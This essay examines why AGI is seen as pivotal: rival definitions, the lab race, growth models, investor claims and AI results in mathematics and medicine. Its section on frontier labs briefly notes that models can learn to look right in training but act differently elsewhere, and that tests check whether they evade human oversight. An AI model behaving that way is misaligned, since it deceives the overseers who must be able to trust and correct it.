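# Why AGI is treated as a pivotal milestone, and how a race to build it affects safety and competition

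## What AGI means and who is trying to build it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Older AI systems were narrow. A chess program, for example, could only play chess. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other companies want systems that can do nearly any mental work a person can do with a computer, and they are spending heavily to build them first.

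The term AGI is older than these companies. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper for systems that rival the human brain and can do industrial or military work that would otherwise need human intelligence. He was writing about international security, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The computer scientist Shane Legg coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), and it became the title of a book that Ben Goertzel co-edited. Serious researchers mostly avoided the subject. Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that people who talked of building thinking machines in the 1990s were seen as cranks. The meaning of AGI has since changed so much that it arrived years ago by some older definitions, while by others essential parts are still missing.

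### Four definitions

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in the most economic terms. Its 2018 Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This wording doesn't exclude physical work, so a strict reading might require robots that can do jobs such as fitting a boiler. It also leaves open what counts as economically valuable. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that this depends on wages, regulation and institutions.

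Morris (2023) and co-authors at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, prefer to define AGI by levels rather than a single threshold. They grade a system on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. The performance grades, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises them, start at "no AI" and run through Emerging (level with an unskilled person or slightly better), Competent (at least the median skilled adult), Expert (90th percentile) and Virtuoso (99th) to Superhuman (better than everyone). The ChatGPT of 2023 was general, but only Emerging. The grades depend on what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it, so a model could become an Expert AGI in a laboratory without affecting any jobs.

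The scale came without a test, so in March 2026 Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, proposed one. They divide cognition into ten faculties and would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile shows the share of people the system beats in each faculty. They judged existing benchmarks too weak for this test, with large gaps in attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's grasp of its own thinking).

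*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems against that standard. The score covers ten abilities, each worth 10 points: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. These abilities are derived from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results. A system that scores 100 counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage because it could not go on learning from experience. The equal weights are a choice, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can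 mislead, since a system with 90 points and no lasting memory would still have a kind of amnesia. They also do not offer the score as a forecast of automation.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "powerful AI" instead of AGI. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, quoted in Leonhard's *Defining artificial general intelligence* (2024), describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch. According to a short review, *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, the model must also work autonomously for long periods, use digital tools, run as many cooperating copies, and work much faster than people. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

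Amodei's standard of a Nobel laureate is much higher than that of a well-educated adult. His definition is also the only one of the four that includes how many copies of a system run and how fast, as well as how capable it is. Much of the economic case for AGI's importance depends on those two numbers.

### How GPT-6 Astra fares

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." A week later, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the model's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench,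 which is closer to everyday office work.

Astra is at least an Emerging AGI on Google DeepMind's scale, since the ChatGPT of 2023 already had that rating. The public evidence does not show that it meets the definition in OpenAI's own Charter, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Astra fails more than half of a test of office work, although the test's percentages are not comparisons with human workers and so do not prove that it falls short. Astra seems to fit Amodei's definition only in part, because its mathematics looks like the work of the Nobel laureate he describes but its office work does not.

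A second dispute is about whether to judge a model alone or together with the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, and 99.9% with an adapter that carries its reasoning from one request to the next. Burnell and colleagues want to evaluate whole systems, including built-in tools, which favours the higher figure. Hendrycks and colleagues think that using a long working memory to make up for missing long-term memory creates an illusion of generality, and they call such workarounds "capability contortions". The two definitions can therefore lead to different judgements of the same model on the same test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

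### AGI and superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people in nearly every field. It differs from AGI in its level of ability, which is separate from how general it is. Musser points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. The first large language models were general, though barely articulate.

Google DeepMind's researchers have used two thresholds. The top grade of the 2023 scale is a general system that outperforms every individual human. *From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher threshold, a system more capable than large organisations of people, such as a whole company or university. How quickly AI could move from the first threshold to the second depends largely on whether AI systems can take over AI research.

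People often use "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence. The White House has added to the confusion by using "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI.

### What a frontier lab does

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. It trains a model on vast amounts of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Finally, it tests the model and sells access to it. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors that run most AI, to train Astra, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

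Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is difficult because training rewards behaviour that looks right to the grader, and a model can learn to look right in training but act differently elsewhere. Safety testing examines what damage a model could do, such as breaking into computer networks, and whether it tends to do such things or evade human oversight. Labs use the results to decide which safeguards to add and sometimes who gets access.

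All of this takes computing power, people and time that companies could also use to make models more capable. A processor running a safety experiment is not training the next model or serving customers, and many of the people who can do alignment research could also improve the product. Time is the scarcest of the three when rivals are close. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after finding that the model's hacking abilities might reach the "critical" level in its safety framework. That framework is the company's published rules on which safeguards a dangerous model needs. In the week Astra came out, Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models.

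OpenAI's 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond* calls the split between safety and capabilities a false dichotomy, arguing that the company's best safety work came from working with its most capable models. That is plausible, since a model that ignores instructions is both dangerous and a bad product. But in the same passage, OpenAI also wants the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to rise, which suggests that the two don't always advance together.

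### How the goal spread

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. According to 程 (2026) in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, Hassabis planned from the start to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Google bought the company in 2014.

OpenAI began partly as a reaction to that purchase. In 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. Altman, Musk, Brockman and others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit that December.

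Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI after disagreements over how to develop AI safely, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic says that powerful AI is coming in any case, so it is better to have developers who put safety first at the frontier. Altman had reasoned in much the same way about Google. The argument may have been right in both cases, but it also led to a new competitor each time.

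Until late 2022, the effort to build AGI was mostly a contest among researchers. Then, on November 30, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which by one estimate had 100 million monthly users within about two months. Google merged its two main AI labs the following spring. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded a rival lab, xAI, and investors began to see a mass market for AI models.

### The promise in the OpenAI Charter

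OpenAI's Charter warns that late-stage AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Unusually for a company, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

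The promise is vague because the Charter doesn't say who decides whether a rival is safety-conscious or how good its chances are, and this has begun to matter. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI might arrive within one to two years, as Fortune (2026) reported. "Might" is weaker than "better-than-even", and he wasn't speaking only of Anthropic. Still, such a forecast from the head of a rival lab is close to the situation the clause describes, and OpenAI continued to compete after he made it.

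The Charter was still on OpenAI's website, with both the warning and the promise, on June 24, 2026. That April, Altman (2026) had published *Our principles*. Its five principles do not include the promise to stand aside. The nearest thing to it is an expectation that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This does not oblige OpenAI to give up the lead. Altman also commits to being open about when, how and why the company's principles change, but he does not mention the Charter's promise. OpenAI (2026), in its June public policy agenda, names the five principles as the ones that guide its work.

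### Who leads in late 2026

Three American companies lead the field. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Meta and xAI, which is now part of Musk's SpaceX, also train large models, as do Chinese developers such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The best models with published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone can download and run) are Chinese and trail the leaders by some months.

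Of the three leaders, OpenAI has come closest to saying that it has reached AGI. Brockman said of the Astra release that he personally thinks "we're there". Asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and noted that the term no longer triggers anything in a contract, as it once did in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Altman had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term". Google DeepMind held in September that AGI is close (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). In October Hassabis, who had given longer estimates for years, put it two to three years away (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon'*). His demanding test for AGI is whether a system that knows only the science of 1901 can arrive at Einstein's discoveries of 1905 by itself.

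OpenAI's leaders now talk about superintelligence rather than AGI. In the OpenAI post *People must remain in control of the future*, dated November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

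## Why AGI is expected to change economic growth

A country can use part of its output to build up its machines, buildings and software, which economists call capital. It can't increase its supply of labour in the same way, because that depends on births, migration and working hours. AI that could do a person's job would remove this limit, since a company could get more labour by buying more chips. Most arguments that AGI would transform the economy start from this point.

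### When output can buy labour

Economists often describe an economy with a production function such as this one:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Y is total output, K is capital and L is labour. A is the level of technology, or how much the economy gets out of a given amount of capital and labour. The exponents reflect that about two thirds of American income goes to workers. If capital doubles while labour stays the same, output rises by only 26%, because the same people now have twice as many machines to run. A second doubling takes twice as much investment as the first and again adds only 26%. Investment alone therefore can't keep income per person growing for long. Lasting growth has to come from A, which rises when people have new ideas.

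If AI and robots can do every task, machines replace L as well, and the function becomes:

Y = A × K

If machines can do all the work, output (Y) equals the level of technology (A) times the capital stock (K), so doubling the machines doubles output. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume that an economy invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital a year to wear, and starts with capital worth two and a half years of output. With these values, investment adds 8% a year to the capital stock, for net growth of 3%. An economy that depends on human labour can sustain that pace only if its workforce or technology also grows, but an economy with Y = A × K can sustain it without either. Better technology also raises the growth rate in such an economy. If A doubles, the same 20% of output buys twice as many machines relative to the existing stock, and growth rises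 from 3% to 11% a year. If A rises a little more than fourfold, growth reaches 30%.

So far, humans have produced the ideas that raise A. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, also considered AI that produces ideas. Output then buys AI researchers, which raise A, and a higher A yields more output to spend on research. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Jones and Tonetti assume this happens very quickly, with each doubling of the stock of ideas requiring eight times as much research to keep it growing at the same rate. Growth can still explode in their model, but only once machines have taken over the last essential human tasks.

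### What counts as explosive

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) asks whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. World output grows by roughly 3% a year, so explosive growth would mean about 30% a year. At that rate, output would double in under three years instead of about 23.

Growth theorists also use the word more strictly, for growth that keeps accelerating until the equations give infinite output at a finite date. Jones and Tonetti offer a simple version, in which X is the size of the economy and starts at 1:

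dX/dt = g × X^Φ

When Φ is greater than 1, a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one, and X becomes infinite after 1 / ((Φ − 1) × g) years. With initial growth of 4.2% and a Φ of 2.06, that takes between 22 and 23 years. Long before income became infinite, the economy would run into physical limits that the equation leaves out. An economy growing at a steady 30% a year would not be explosive in this stricter sense.

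The main argument that Erdil and Besiroglu examine starts with a feedback loop that held for most of human history. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. An AI workforce could restore it, and could grow much faster than a human population because companies can copy software as fast as they can build the chips to run it. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They called explosive growth plausible but warned against high confidence in it.

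### The bottleneck objection

All of this depends on machines doing every task. Suppose a project takes a team 100 hours, with 80 spent on tasks that AI can do and 20 on tasks that it can't, such as winning a client's trust. Even if AI does its part instantly, the team can finish at most five projects in the time that one used to take, because each still needs 20 human hours.

Economists have known a version of this problem since the 1960s as Baumol's cost disease. As some industries become more productive, those that are hard to improve, such as nursing or live music, take up a growing share of spending and hold back average productivity growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied the idea to AI, arguing that whatever is essential and hard to improve may limit growth, however well the economy does everything else. Charles Jones, who worked on both that chapter and the paper with Tonetti, illustrates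 this with computers. A desktop machine today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, he writes in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), yet the American economy kept growing at about 2% a year.

How low the ceiling is depends on how easily the economy can make do with less of the scarce task. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, every product needs its tasks in fixed proportions, as in the team's projects. At σ = 1 or above, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of any other, and the ceiling disappears. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They show that if AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, output is multiplied by:

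(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The first two rows below are their own examples, and the third applies the formula to 80% of the economy.

| Tasks made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| All work that a remote worker could do (one third) | +19% | +50% | 3.4 times |
| Four fifths of the economy | 2 times | 5 times | 125 times |

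The second row is close to what many people mean by AGI. With σ at 0.3, unlimited free office work would raise output by less than a fifth. That figure is probably too low, because the formula leaves the output of all other tasks unchanged, as if the displaced office workers never found other work. In the team's case, moving the freed hours to the remaining tasks produced the entire gain. Across an economy, the gain from such moves depends on how many displaced workers can do the remaining jobs, such as accountants who can become electricians. The result is also sensitive to σ. Automating four fifths of the economy doubles output in the first column and raises it 125-fold in the last.

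Jones and Tonetti then simulated growth over time, with AI automating both goods and research. In their first scenario, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, in which machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have. Growth rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been without the acceleration. In the second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060.

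Both results change in the long run if people must always do some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. If people must always do just 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their work. But in the first scenario, the paths with and without such tasks look the same for 75 years, so we could learn very little from near-term growth about which path the economy is on.

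These simulations rest on rough data. To estimate when machines took over each task, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks of several industries and judge how automated each was in different years. They call this a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of the gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The second scenario also starts too fast, with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the American trend.

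Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gave a much-cited low estimate. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would profitably take over within ten years by the average cost saving on each, and found that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs in the same year and arrived at 0.7 points. Acemoglu took his savings figures from early experiments with chatbots as assistants. This was reasonable in 2024, but those experiments are weak evidence for the effects of agents that can finish a day's programming alone, and even weaker evidence for the effects of AGI.

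### Replies to the objection

Output could grow very fast even if it eventually reaches a ceiling. If it rose fivefold over ten years and then stopped rising, the economy would grow by about 17% a year during that decade. Very few countries have ever grown that fast for so long.

Slow GDP growth can also hide large changes within sectors. Coey (2025) argues that AI could transform broad sectors of the economy and greatly raise living standards despite cost disease. If legal advice and software become nearly free while the price of childcare stays the same, GDP may grow slowly because people now spend most of their money on childcare, but they would still be better off. Coey therefore finds it more useful to ask how much more productive each sector becomes.

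The largest disagreement is over how soon AI will remove the bottlenecks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between the two camps mainly to how seriously they take weak links, the economists' term for such bottlenecks. A July reply, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), accepts much of Jones's reasoning but forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. It lists 13% growth for 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, compared with 9.6% in the March version of Jones's paper.

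Past data cannot settle this disagreement, because no earlier technology could take over new tasks without people first designing a machine for each one. AGI might be able to, at least for work done on a computer. But most definitions of AGI cover only cognitive work, and explosive growth also requires robots that can do jobs such as wiring a building, or an economy that needs far fewer electricians. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth would explode if the last weak link, meaning the last task holding back output, were automated. The two sides therefore share most of the theory but disagree about timing, and a forecast of 30% growth by 2040 depends largely on how soon robots can do physical work.

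AI could cause harm quickly even if its economic benefits arrive slowly. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that a single broken link can damage a whole chain. AI that is superhuman only at software might add little to growth and still help someone hack the financial system.

### What AI has changed so far

Programming is the best place to look for these effects, because AI is good at it and programmers leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, matching their activity to records of their AI tool use. In a matched event study, they compared each developer before and after starting to use a tool with similar developers who had not started at the time. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40%. The cumulative increase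 was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

Much less of the extra coding reached users. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, it led to 50% more projects and 30% more software releases. Quartz (2026) reported an even wider gap for the latest tools, with 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. From the whole pattern, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. That is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, although the two numbers measure different kinds of substitution.

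This is good evidence for bottlenecks in 2026 but weaker evidence that they will last, because testing, review and release are also computer work, and AI companies are trying to automate them next. Public releases also don't include software that a company writes for its own use. And developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some may have started just as a busy project began, and matching can't fully correct for this.

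Randomised trials avoid that last problem, but the largest set of them tested older tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three company experiments with 4,867 developers, a random subset of whom got an early coding assistant. Those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Programmers' own impressions are more positive. In a Google survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, more than 80% said that AI had made them more productive. Scientific American reported this result in an article on studies that found developers were working longer hours and fixing more problems after release.

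### What the labs tell investors

AI companies base the sums they present to investors on the argument about labour. In August 2026 Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market was worth more than $30 trillion, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’ is worth…*. That is about a quarter of world GDP. A total addressable market is the yearly revenue a company would earn if it captured an entire market, and Anthropic reportedly counted all the work that AI models could do. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist, told Nolan that for products like Claude the market is "essentially the labor market for that work output". He expects professional investors to treat the number as a kind of mission statement and to build their own forecasts from contracts and products. Anthropic's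 own reported sales target for the end of the decade is much smaller, at nearly $200 billion a year, which is less than 1% of the $30 trillion.

The $30 trillion is closer to what AI could be worth to society than to what any company could earn. Suppose a model does legal work for which a client used to pay $10,000, and the computing costs $50. A lab with the only such model can charge thousands, but if a second lab has an equally good one, competition pushes the price towards $50 and the client keeps nearly all of the gain. Society saves the same amount of legal work in both cases. The first lab to build such a model gains the profit it makes before rivals catch up, which could be large or could end within months.

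The theory of weak links supports the same conclusion. When one kind of work becomes extremely cheap while other work stays scarce, people spend a shrinking share of their income on the cheap kind. In Jones and Tonetti's model, which assumes competitive markets, that share falls towards zero as AI's output grows without limit. Today's wage bill for office work is therefore a poor guide to what customers would pay once AI could do all of it. A single company with no serious rivals could hold back supply and keep prices up, but no company seems to be in that position now. Brunicki thinks specialised models built on cheaper open systems could easily cut into Anthropic's share, and Axios judged in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that the market was unlikely to be winner-take-all.

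Suppliers take a large part of the money too. Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion of it on computing, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), which covers the prospectus the company filed in October before going public. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of the year came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also invest in the company, rent computers to it and compete with it.

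Investors are nonetheless paying for a great deal of future growth. Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called a record. The offer price valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). That was below the $1.8 to $2 trillion Tully had expected, but still about 22 times annualized third-quarter revenue. The shares closed their first day 17% higher, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Rivals are raising similar sums. SpaceX, which owns xAI, initially raised $75 billion from its share sale in June, and Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out.

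Anthropic has already promised much of the money to suppliers. Tully counts seven computing contracts worth $630 billion. The company can't cancel about 70% of that, or $441 billion, and must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. This is about six and a half years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Fried (2026) points out in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that the company's income is much less certain, because many customers pay by use and make no commitment beyond the current year. They can leave as soon as a rival has a better model or a cheaper one that is good enough.

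A company with fixed costs and customers who can leave loses money by waiting. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX alone could reach $3.1 billion a month. Either side can cancel that deal, but only with 90 days' notice, during which Anthropic would owe more than $9 billion. It could use the capacity to serve its existing models, so delaying a new one would not waste all of the money. Anthropic also made an adjusted operating profit in the first half of the year, and with the proceeds of the share sale it has around $200 billion, enough to survive a few slow quarters. But that is less than half of what it must pay under the contracts it can't cancel, and the rest has to come from growth.

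Anthropic's plan for that growth depends on AI that improves AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, industry commentator Mowshowitz (2026) takes this to be the core of the business plan and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this approach fails. He also concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow the development of frontier models unless the rest of the industry does too.

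## Why AGI is expected to speed up science

The most ambitious forecasts about AGI concern science, because a lab could run many copies of a system that does a good researcher's work. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. By comparison, UNESCO counted about 9 million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018.

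In *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes, Amodei predicted that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He notes that a few discoveries, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, opened up whole areas of biology. A small number of people made these discoveries, often more than one each, and he infers from this that skill matters more than luck. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria for about 25 years before anyone realized it could edit genes, so he thinks many such discoveries could have been made earlier. With many more skilled researchers, he expects them to happen at least ten times as often.

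Other lab leaders have made similar forecasts with less argument. Hassabis told *60 Minutes* in 2025 that AI could help cure all disease, perhaps within a decade or so, and that designing a drug might take months or weeks instead of years, though design is only the first part of getting a drug to patients. Altman made a conditional claim in *The Gentle Singularity* the same year, writing that progress would be quite different if people could do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month".

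### What extra researchers can't hurry

Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. Some fields lack data, such as particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but few accelerators to test them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Human rules and habits, including clinical trial rules, slow things down. And nobody can break the laws of physics. He is open to 1,000 years of progress happening in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year.

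AI can multiply the thinking and computing that go into research, such as reading papers, choosing hypotheses, designing experiments and analysing results, and it can run many projects at once. But it can't easily shorten the waiting that research also involves. Finding out whether a cancer drug improves five-year survival takes five years, however many researchers study the data. New telescopes and accelerators also take years to build.

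Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, four in the laboratory and six in trials. If AI does the laboratory part ten times as fast, the drug still takes 6.4 years. A large AI workforce could develop ten times as many drugs at once, so patients would eventually get ten times as many new drugs each year. But if the second drug builds on what the first one's trials showed, the two take nearly 13 years, however many researchers there are. Fifty years of biology contains many such sequences, and whether the forecast holds depends on how many of them AI can skip or shorten.

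Amodei answers that trials are slow largely because many drugs barely work. This is partly right. A trial needs about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large, and the first Covid vaccines went through trials in under a year. But better drugs would not speed up the search for side effects that take years to appear, or trials in diseases that develop slowly.

### Mathematics and computer science in 2026

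Mathematics has almost none of these waits, and AI progress there in 2026 was faster than most experts had predicted. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Fortnow wrote that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, which implies that it tried more than 3,700. In 2022 he had thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs. He wrote in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he had failed to imagine it would find the proofs itself within five years.

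Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n on-off switches and a list of conditions, each of which involves three switches. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes 2^n steps, so each extra switch doubles the work. Better methods exist, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that none could escape this kind of growth. In their hypothesis, there is a fixed number c, greater than zero, such that every algorithm needs at least this many steps in the worst case:

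2^(c × n)

If c were 0.1, for example, every ten extra switches would double the work. Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out constants and smaller factors, it is:

2^(n × log log n / √(log n))

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any value of c, the algorithm beats 2^(c × n) once the puzzle is large enough. The hypothesis is therefore false.

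According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a Claude research model found the paper's core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, producing 14 million tokens (fragments of words) in the process. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Two other researchers, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, posted simpler proofs within days.

The algorithm has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's best version tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (switches and conditions). The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. The result matters for theory because researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Those arguments have lost their support, though Computational Complexity points out that their conclusions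 may still be true.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed much more from a person than most of OpenAI's October results, which came from a single prompt, as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a known estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with Claude for months. He steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The result seems to have required Alpöge's expertise, according to Quanta Magazine's mathematics column *Transformation*.

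Few people expected the proof so soon. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A panel of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had given a 10% chance that anyone, human or AI, would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. After such misses, confident claims about what AI can't do in mathematics deserve little trust. But Williams says this kind of ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

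Tao had also said in March that the problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to that of the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov by searching further ahead than any human could. If that is right, AI can get a long way by combining existing knowledge more widely than any one person can. Hassabis's test for AGI, which is to work out Einstein's 1905 ideas from the science of 1901, may require something else.

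### Two results in medicine

Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. This took about 18 months and was finished by early 2021. Journal evidence on whether the drug might help patients came only in June 2025, when Xu, Ren and colleagues published *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. They randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, mainly to test safety. They also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. That volume rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo.

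That is encouraging, but the groups were so small that the margins of error overlap. Nintedanib, an existing drug for the same disease, was tested for 52 weeks in two trials with 1,066 patients before approval. Rentosertib would probably need similar trials. AI shortened the design stage, and the trials have already taken much longer than that stage did.

Antibiotics designed by AI were at an earlier stage in 2025. In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues used AI to generate and screen more than 36 million possible compounds. They made 24 in the laboratory, and seven killed bacteria or stopped their growth, which is a good success rate. Two worked against drug-resistant infections in mice, but neither had been tested in people.

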